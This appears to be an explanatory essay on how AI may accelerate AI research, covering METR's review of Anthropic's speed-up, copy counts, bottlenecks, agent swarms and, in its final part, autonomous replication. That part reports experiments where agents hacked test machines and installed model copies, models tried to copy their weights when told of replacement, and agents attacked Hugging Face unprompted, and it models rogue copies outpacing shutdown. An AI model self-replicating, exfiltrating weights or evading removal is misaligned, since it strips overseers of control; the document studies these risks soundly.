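The 80 per cent guess matters because progress can be twice as fast as before without being twice as fast as it would be without AI. If progress is running at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without that contribution would still run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI is therefore making it about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end. These figures leave out any help that Anthropic's researchers were already getting from AI before October 2025.

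METR says its estimate of the overall acceleration may be too high if METR gave too little weight to improvements in Anthropic's research that had nothing to do with AI, or to the AECI's focus on verifiable tasks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look fast by comparison. METR says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, AI is taking over more research tasks, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

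A slow starting period would help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. But the drop could also occur if Anthropic really had accelerated and its rivals had accelerated less or not at all.

Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind these judgements. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it all together.

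Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a reply that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" to go faster and add to the risks that worry METR. He also said that Anthropic planned to publish, "in the coming weeks", its own analysis of how fast it is progressing (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

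METR's initial skepticism gives some reason to trust its conclusion. The team thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the project's staff came to believe that the rate of progress had about doubled, although they still disagreed among themselves.

### Staff estimates and code counts

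In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

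METR (2026) had raised similar objections in the spring, when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. It criticised the staff survey for its sample size, question framing and coarse answer options. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their speed. In a trial in the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer over their tasks when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster.

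That trial involved much weaker AI than Anthropic's staff use now, and METR has struggled to repeat it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a larger experiment, begun in August 2025, gave unreliable results. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed many of the people AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not accurately time developers who ran several agents at once. Controlled experiments, which should be the best evidence, became harder to run as the tools became more useful.

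The staff estimates may conflict less with METR's result than they appear to. If half of a researcher's job became twelve times as fast and the other half did not change, the researcher would do only about 1.8 times as much work. Research speed also rises less than proportionally with labour. In Jones's model, if λ is 0.6 and labour supplies 60 per cent of research input, twelve times as much labour makes progress only about 2.4 times as fast. The most capable internal model was also new, so it can have contributed little to the previous year's progress.

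Code output is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code a day to the company's shared software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies a large gain in research output. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, all the economic models he considers imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

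Much of Kwa's argument depends on that assumption about each line of code. An AI system may write a long program where a person would have written a short one, or build tools that nobody would have thought worth the effort before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the original source of the eightfold figure, warns that it is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

An estimate from outside Anthropic was much lower. In April 2026, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gave reasons to doubt that Mythos had raised staff productivity fourfold. Its low-confidence guess was that AI was helping as much as if everyone at the company worked about 1.55 times as fast. For research engineering alone, the guess was 1.75.

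Even that would make progress less than 1.55 times as fast, because research also needs compute. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's central figures imply that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which counts against that forecast, although the lowest figures METR considers plausible would fit it.

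### Anthropic's own estimates

When Anthropic assesses the risks of automated research, it treats a twofold speed-up as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The public version of its August 2026 Risk Report described the gain from AI as significant but below that threshold.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because none of these methods is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

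Anthropic acknowledged that its confidence had fallen. Benzinga (2026) reported that models had begun to score too high on the company's most concrete tests for those tests to register further improvement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

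According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September technical document for Claude Opus 5.5. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who read her colleagues' report in November and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

These positions are closer than they seem, because the figures measure different things. In August, Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. METR's figure of about two compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace. Excluding other causes, METR's central figures imply that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's September estimate and below a threshold of two. But METR's range extends above two on either measure.

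Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. In September 2026 it put the share at 26 per cent for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, extends this trend and finds that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

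Six months of figures are weak evidence for such a projection, especially as Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Claude might lead a project that a person could have finished just as quickly, or greatly speed up one that a person leads. Staff told METR that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

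### Reasons for doubt

Some critics think that the usual measures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's time horizon with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs inside those companies. He finds that real work is far messier than the tests and that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice. The gap is also growing. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, and it fell behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a fast takeoff.

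Naam attributes much of the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. A test needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the work that people find difficult, such as deciding what to do when the goal is unclear.

METR only partly answers Naam. Its investigation offers evidence from inside Anthropic, which Naam hardly discusses because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. But METR's main conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer ones. If AI is getting better at running experiments much faster than at choosing them, people will still have to choose them, which will limit how much AI can speed up AI research.

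Naam's data have a weakness too. Staff choose which tasks to give an AI system, and they may hand over harder ones as they come to trust it. A task that takes a person two hours in October could then be harder than a two-hour task in June. The success rate would rise slowly, or not at all, even if the models were improving quickly.

Another doubt is whether a company speeds up its research by getting more from each dollar or by spending more, which it cannot do indefinitely. METR's finding removes this worry for training compute, but running AI agents also takes compute. If Anthropic doubled its pace by buying much more AI labour, the next doubling might be too expensive.

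So far, revenue has been growing quickly enough to support much higher spending. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. The combined growth rate could rise like this without any company speeding up. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate moves towards tenfold as Anthropic's share of the total grows. Todd thinks the crucial question is whether Anthropic can keep growing at close to tenfold a year once it accounts for most of the revenue.

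Even an accurate measurement showing that AI had doubled the pace of AI research would not show whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep increasing that pace. Better tools might double it only once, or each improvement in AI might speed up the next.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that over the past year Anthropic's pace rose from its old rate to twice that rate, while the company made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The next ten years' worth could then take very different lengths of time:

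| What happens to the pace | Time for the next ten years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old rate | 5 years |
| It rises by half the old rate with each further year's worth of progress | about 2.5 years |
| It doubles with every two further years' worth of progress | about 17 months |

All three continuations start from the same doubling. In the first, feedback from AI to research no longer increases the rate of progress. In the second, growth is exponential. In the third, growth is faster than exponential, and modelled progress becomes infinite less than a month after the ten years' worth is complete. Epoch found that two straight lines, the second steeper, best describe earlier progress, which slightly supports the first continuation. But Epoch attributed that speed-up mainly to reasoning models, so it may not be a good guide to one caused by AI research labour.

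Direct evidence of a bottleneck would help to choose between these possibilities. METR did not see any significant limit on progress over the next 12 months from algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu thought that limited compute for experiments could prevent an intelligence explosion. However, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it is not confident in its present view. It concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but warns that it may have missed something important. Outside researchers cannot yet test that conclusion because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

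## How copying multiplies AI labour

An AI developer can add research labour without improving its models, because every new copy of a model starts with what the original learned in training. The developer pays for that training once, whereas each new human researcher has to learn mathematics, programming and laboratory practice from the beginning.

Instances can also share what they learn later. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that new instances can start with the same background text as well as the same training, and can exchange code and experiment records without years of education.

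This sharing is slower than it sounds, because running a model does not change it. An instance keeps what it learns during a task in its context, the text it is working from, and loses it afterwards unless it saves a record. To build a lesson into every future instance, the developer has to train the model further and replace the old file. That can take a long time, but the developer only has to do it once for any number of copies.

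### How many copies the hardware could run

Training a large model takes so much hardware that the same machines can afterwards run many copies of it. Suppose a training run takes 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations over 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the hardware carries out about 6.4 × 10^19 operations a second. Suppose the finished model needs 10^12 operations to produce one token, the word fragment that language models read and write. The hardware could then produce about 64 million tokens a second. If each AI worker produces 10 tokens a second, that is enough for about 6.4 million workers.

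The table shows how the answer moves when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | AI workers |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 million |
| The training run lasts 180 days, with the same total of operations | 3.2 million |
| The model needs 10^13 operations per token | 640,000 |
| The model needs 10^11 operations per token | 64 million |
| The hardware is a quarter as efficient at running the model as at training it | 1.6 million |
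| Only a tenth of the hardware runs AI workers | 640,000 |
| Each worker produces 100 tokens a second | 640,000 |
| Each worker produces 100 tokens a minute | 39 million |

Operations per token depend mainly on the size of the model. Efficiency matters because a chip generating text one token at a time is often idle while data arrives from memory.

Because the unfavourable changes multiply, a model that needs 10^13 operations per token, running on a tenth of the hardware at a quarter of the efficiency, gives only 16,000 workers. The calculation also leaves out what each worker can do. An AI system that needs ten tokens of trial and error for every token a person would need does a tenth of the work, and one that cannot do the job contributes nothing, however many copies run.

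Anthropic already runs more agents than that pessimistic total. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They are not equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers, because Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which would be a surprisingly small gain if each agent had matched a human researcher.

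*Research acceleration*, from the rival company OpenAI, estimates that in October the company's agents, working alone, completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The agents are expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000.

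### More, faster and better copies

With more hardware, or a model that needs less computation, an operator can run more copies, run each copy faster, or run a more capable model. Counting all three as extra workers hides the fact that they help with different things. A thousand copies can test a thousand ideas at once, but they cannot start the second step of an argument before finishing the first. A faster copy gets through the steps sooner, while a more capable model may need fewer steps or find one that the others would have missed.

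Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined all three in a well-known forecast from 2024. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, enough to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers day and night. He assumes that people think at about 100 tokens a minute and that the cost per token of running the best models stays roughly constant.

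His figure of 100 million researchers is closer to 6.4 million than it looks. At 100 tokens a minute each, they need about 170 million tokens a second, which is 2.6 times the output of the hardware in the example above. The rest of the difference comes from his assumption that each researcher works more slowly and needs only a sixth as many tokens a second.

The 100 million are human equivalents rather than separate copies. Aschenbrenner suggests that an operator could run 1 million copies at 100 times human speed, which comes to the same total. But he then predicts 100 million researchers who each work at 100 times human speed, which is a hundred times as much labour. That larger figure depends on the AI researchers quickly making their own models 10 or 100 times as fast. As evidence that such gains are possible, he says that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about ten times as fast as the original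 GPT-4 a year later, with similar scores on reasoning tests.

Aschenbrenner predicts that a millionfold increase in research effort would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast, so that a decade of progress would take a year. In Jones's model, with labour as the only input, this corresponds to a value of about 0.17 for λ, the exponent that allows for duplicated work. Aschenbrenner's forecast already assumes that most of the added labour would be wasted, so showing that most of the copies would add little is not enough to refute it.

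In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Each automated researcher would then do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, according to a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion. Patel estimates that today's AI already works about 10 times as fast as people, and it can also work through nights and weekends. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so the two advantages multiply to 42, close to his figure.

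The fiftyfold gain in work done could speed up progress by much less. Suppose waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a project's time. If an AI researcher did everything else 50 times as fast, the whole project would go only about 4.6 times as fast. The AI researcher could work on other projects while it waited, so its total output might still rise fiftyfold, but only if there was enough hardware for all the extra experiments.

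### Growth of 25-fold a year

Replacing a person with a faster worker raises output once, but for the AI workforce to keep growing, operators need more hardware or models that are cheaper to run. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought estimated in March 2025 that if current trends lasted until AI did as much research as people, AI research effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

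The 25-fold figure is the product of two trends. Each year, the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. For the second trend, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, with a faster model that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge and cost about $0.04 when they wrote.

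They also support the tenfold figure with an argument from training. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make a given amount of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these trends increase effective training compute more than tenfold a year. Every doubling of effective compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability.

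The estimate counts only additional copies of equal ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools, might triple that growth to 75-fold a year. Developers could also use the gains to build more capable models, which might be more useful than extra copies, since in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers.

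AI research effort growing 25-fold a year doubles about every 79 days, while human effort growing 4 per cent a year takes about 18 years to double. Measured by doubling time, AI effort is growing about 80 times as fast. Forethought's figure of more than 500 times compares the annual percentage increases (2,400 per cent against 4). AI would still overtake people abruptly. A year before the two were equal, AI would add only 4 per cent to human research effort, and a year afterwards it would be doing 25 times as much research as people.

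The tenfold fall in costs is the weaker part of the estimate. Prices reflect competition and profit margins as well as computation, and a cheap model may match an older one on a test but be worse at research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect effective training compute to grow only about fivefold a year over the following decade. If running costs also fell only fivefold a year, the growth in AI effort would be halved to about 12-fold.

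The efficiency estimates that Tadepalli collected are lower still. If efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year, AI effort would grow eightfold a year. If it improved by only 9 per cent, effort would grow about 2.7-fold, nearly all of it from new hardware. Going from Anthropic's 30,000 agents to the 6.4 million workers in the example would take about 20 months at 25-fold growth, two and a half years at eightfold and more than five years at 2.7-fold. Even the slowest of these rates is far faster than any human profession could grow.

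### Duplicated work

More workers speed up research only if they do something that others have not already done. Two teams that discover the same algorithm are worth little more than one. The exponent λ accounts for this duplication, but using it still means assuming that every doubling of the workforce raises the pace of research by the same proportion, however large the workforce gets.

Trammell finds this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Research also depends, he argues, on "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many workers divide a problem, coordinate and combine their results. If these tools and methods improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual models of an intelligence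 explosion hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate of technology without making that rate rise indefinitely. Trammell does not estimate which case applies, and says that hardly anyone has studied the question.

Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate each other's work because they share the same biases. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Experiments by NTT Research, a corporate laboratory, and Harvard University point the same way. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that groups of mixed models did better than groups of identical ones. The researchers also found that beyond a certain size, groups could split into camps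 instead of agreeing, according to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*

Developers may be able to train much of this problem away. Trammell expects them eventually to produce AI teams with more varied ways of thinking than human teams have. Newer models are also learning to coordinate. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to achieve objectives together. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* is by a teacher of managers who once expected that people would need to design organisations for AI agents carefully, but who now thinks AI can learn to organise work too.

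### Experiments on the same hardware

A chip that is running an automated researcher can't be used for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that AI companies use about 60 per cent of their compute to serve customers, 30 per cent to train the next model and 10 per cent for experiments. It argues that if an automated researcher's ideas were only as good as the best human researcher's, a company should run no copies, because it already has more ideas than it can test. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint on faster progress was the time experiments take to run.

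But besides supplying ideas, AI researchers write code, watch training runs and catch mistakes, which can make each experiment more valuable. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that agents are worth the hardware.

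Aschenbrenner accepts that compute for experiments is probably the most important bottleneck, but he bases his case for a tenfold speed-up on using that compute better. He says colleagues at AI companies agreed that most projects could use three to ten times less compute if researchers avoided trivial bugs, got things right the first time and ran only the most informative experiments. This is informal testimony, and even if it is right, only the top of that range gives the full tenfold gain. Otherwise, AI researchers would have to make up the difference through better judgement or experiments on smaller models.

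Situational Awareness also includes an objection from Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, so if extra research effort were so valuable, they should be contributing more to progress at the leading companies. One explanation is that academics have much less hardware, which suggests that labour without compute achieves little. But academics also cannot see the companies' code or unpublished results, which AI researchers inside a company could see.

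### Insight that has to come in sequence

Some steps in research have to wait for earlier ones, however much labour and hardware is available. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) analyses this problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that has to happen in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If people have to make a tenth of the decisions in a project one after another, sharing the rest among ten agents makes the project about 5.3 times as fast. A thousand agents make it 9.9 times as fast, and no number can make it more than ten times as fast.

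Liang treats a task as a long series of decisions. A fixed share are novel, meaning that the AI system doesn't know enough to reliably predict what the person wants. People have to make those decisions, check the results and correct errors. Better agents reduce the human effort needed per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. Liang concedes that this result is "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows almost directly from the assumptions. The paper's simulations use the same assumptions, so they do not test them.

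Liang thinks the assumption most likely to fail is that agents do not learn during a task. An agent that did learn would meet fewer novel decisions as the task went on. Automatic tests could also remove much of the checking. The model does not cover AI that chooses its own goals instead of carrying out a person's wishes.

The novelty bottleneck could therefore delay a takeoff for as long as people have to supply the new ideas, but it would not slow AI that could supply them itself. Each insight would still have to build on earlier ones, and some computations in a training run would still have to wait for others to finish, but people's thinking speed would no longer limit the pace of research.

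Patel doubts that AI research needs much deep insight. He thinks companies mainly want to know which methods work, and that deep learning has advanced for more than a decade without much new theory. If so, AI could make a great deal of progress by searching persistently and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, which current systems do well. Large numbers of copies could share this work, because many of the searches can run at the same time.

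### Evidence from agent swarms

There is little direct evidence of what very large groups of agents can do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents' combined running time was about 100 years. Understanding AI suggests that adding agents may be a new "scaling law", a dependable way to turn more compute into better performance, at least up to a point.

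Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, objects that the number of agents OpenAI ran doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. He finds that adding agents often solves a problem sooner but helps much less with harder problems. The clearest evidence from larger teams suggests that returns are logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 10,000 agents to 100,000 helps no more than going from 10 to 100. Naam contrasts this with a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, which assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's model, doubling the labour can at most double the pace.

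One of Naam's comparisons uses researchers at OpenAI, whose token use rose 124-fold per person while the number of experiments each one ran rose only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments measured progress, λ would be about 0.1. That estimate is probably too low, because hardware also limits the number of experiments, and researchers may have used some of the extra tokens to choose and check them.

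With nothing else changed, 25 times as much labour would make research about 6.9 times as fast if λ were 0.6, but only 1.4 times as fast if λ were 0.1. Naam's results are evidence against a takeoff driven by an increase in the number of copies alone, but weaker evidence against one in which each copy also becomes faster and more capable.

Ho and Whitfill say in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This experiment would separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

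All these limits apply most strongly to new discoveries. Work that uses existing knowledge is often easier to divide, and Liang expects AI agents to speed it up much more than research at the frontier. That includes harmful work, such as breaking into computer systems by known methods. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They formed teams and divided the work without anyone telling them to.

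## Replication without human help

When a company runs more copies of a model, someone chose to start them and can stop them. Growth could also happen without such decisions. An AI system might obtain money or computers and run more copies of itself, which researchers call autonomous replication. An automated industry might use its robots and factories to build more of both, with nobody approving each new machine. The number of AI copies could double in weeks or even hours, and the industry in about a year, but the same simple model of growth describes both.

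### The population model

A population that copies itself grows at a rate set by two others:

growth rate = copying rate − removal rate

Each rate is a share of the existing population per month. Removal covers anything that ends a copy, such as a cloud company closing its account or police seizing the server.

In a hypothetical example, each copy earns $3,000 a month and spends $2,000 on the hardware it runs on, leaving $1,000. Setting up another copy costs $2,000, so each copy can pay for half a new one every month. Without removals, the population grows by 50 per cent a month and doubles in about 1.7 months. The table starts from 100 copies and shows how removals change this growth.

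| Share removed each month | Monthly growth | Doubling time | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.7 months | about 13,000 |
| 20% | 30% | 2.6 months | about 2,300 |
| 40% | 10% | 7.3 months | about 310 |
| 50% | 0% | none | 100 |
| 60% | −10% | none (halves in 6.6 months) | about 28 |

To stop the population growing, defenders have to remove a fixed share of it each month, so the number of copies they must remove rises the longer they wait. Suppose the population grows by 50% a month and defenders can shut down 500 copies a month, however many exist. If there are fewer than 1,000 copies, removals outnumber new copies and the population dies out, but a larger population keeps growing. Left alone, a population of 100 passes 1,000 a little before the end of the sixth month. The same team would therefore succeed if it started in month five but fail if it started in month seven.

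The copies could also run out of profitable work. If competition among them cut each one's income to $2,500, growth would fall to 25 per cent a month, and at $2,000 it would stop. Copies running on stolen hardware would pay no rent, but they would need a steady supply of poorly defended computers powerful enough to run them.

In 2024 METR named this danger "rogue replication". According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR's threat model treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. In the population model, acquiring resources raises the copying rate and evading shutdown lowers the removal rate.

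### Tests of the necessary skills

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separately tests each of the capabilities an AI agent would need to replicate autonomously. The agent must obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), acquire money or compute, install itself on new machines and stay there. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of its 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had success rates above 60 per cent.

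The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and the institute thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. The best models did well at obtaining money and compute but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. An agent would also have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time.

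Air and colleagues, working with Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, then tested much of the sequence in a single task. They told agents to break into another computer on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0 per cent with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4.

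These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it succeeded in only about 15 per cent of all its runs. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The results show that they can install a model on a machine they have broken into, but to copy itself, an agent like Claude would first have to steal its own weights from a well-guarded data centre.

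Qwen models don't face that obstacle, and some of them did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Palisade's researchers gave a single instruction to a small Qwen model running on a computer in Canada. Without further human help, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each.

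If every copy could make another in 54 minutes, one would become about a thousand in nine hours. Most attempts failed, however. In a separate series of tests with a larger Qwen model, 9 per cent of attempts succeeded at the second link in the chain and 6 per cent at the third. If each attempt took 54 minutes, 6 per cent of them succeeded and copies could keep trying, the population would double about every 11 hours. A low success rate alone would therefore not keep growth slow. The calculation also assumes that there are always more vulnerable machines to attack and that nobody removes the copies, and these assumptions matter more.

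Palisade's targets were easy, each with a deliberate flaw and no further defences. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports comments that the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly made to The Guardian. He compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results would be far less frightening in an environment with even moderate monitoring. He added that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. The small Qwen model also needed a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which most poorly defended computers do not have.

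Smaller models could weaken both objections. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices. The models had fewer than 30 billion parameters (weights) and still struggled to complete the whole process, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026).

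In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers ran a small model across 15 cheap television boxes. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that none of this amounts to self-replication. If every copy needed 15 boxes, a network of 15,000 captured boxes would hold only a thousand copies, each much less capable than the models in data centres. Removing the copies could still be slow, because people monitor television boxes less closely than companies monitor their servers.

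A broader review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed point in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, before the steep rise in Palisade's results.

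Uuk and colleagues also suggest that responsible research may never produce realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. Researchers cannot responsibly release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see how far it spreads. The experiments therefore measure the copying rate under favourable conditions but provide almost no evidence about the removal rate, which is also needed to forecast how a real population would grow.

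A model that can replicate also won't necessarily try to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite two experiments that seem to conflict with this. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to the necessary systems. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told they would be replaced. But the researchers had built situations that gave the models a reason to replicate, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary use. Even if models never try spontaneously, a person who wanted to release self-copying software would only have to tell it to replicate, as Palisade did.

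Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then as a checkpoint that did not require them, and in 2026 dropped it from the list of thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not affect whether a model can be released. Those decisions may have been reasonable when models failed nearly every test, but they are harder to defend now that a small, freely available model can complete the replication sequence against easy targets.

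### Factories that build factories

Physical production has always needed human workers, and nobody can increase their number quickly. If AI could operate robots well enough to do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, industry could expand its workforce by building more robots.

The population model applies here too, with wear and tear as the removal rate. If machines produce new machinery equal to 7 per cent of the existing stock each month and 1 per cent wears out, the stock grows by 6 per cent a month and doubles in a year.

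Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates a similar speed. It describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and with present-day technology the robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. In the third, microscopic machines might eventually copy themselves within days or weeks. This last stage is the most speculative because it relies on technology nobody has built and on comparisons with living things.

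Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar figure for robot factories from official statistics. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses tables that record what each of 402 American industries bought from all the others in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if robots did the work and the economy put its output back into growth. He assumes no new technology. His answer depends on what else he includes:

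| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Nearly all output goes into growth | about 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |

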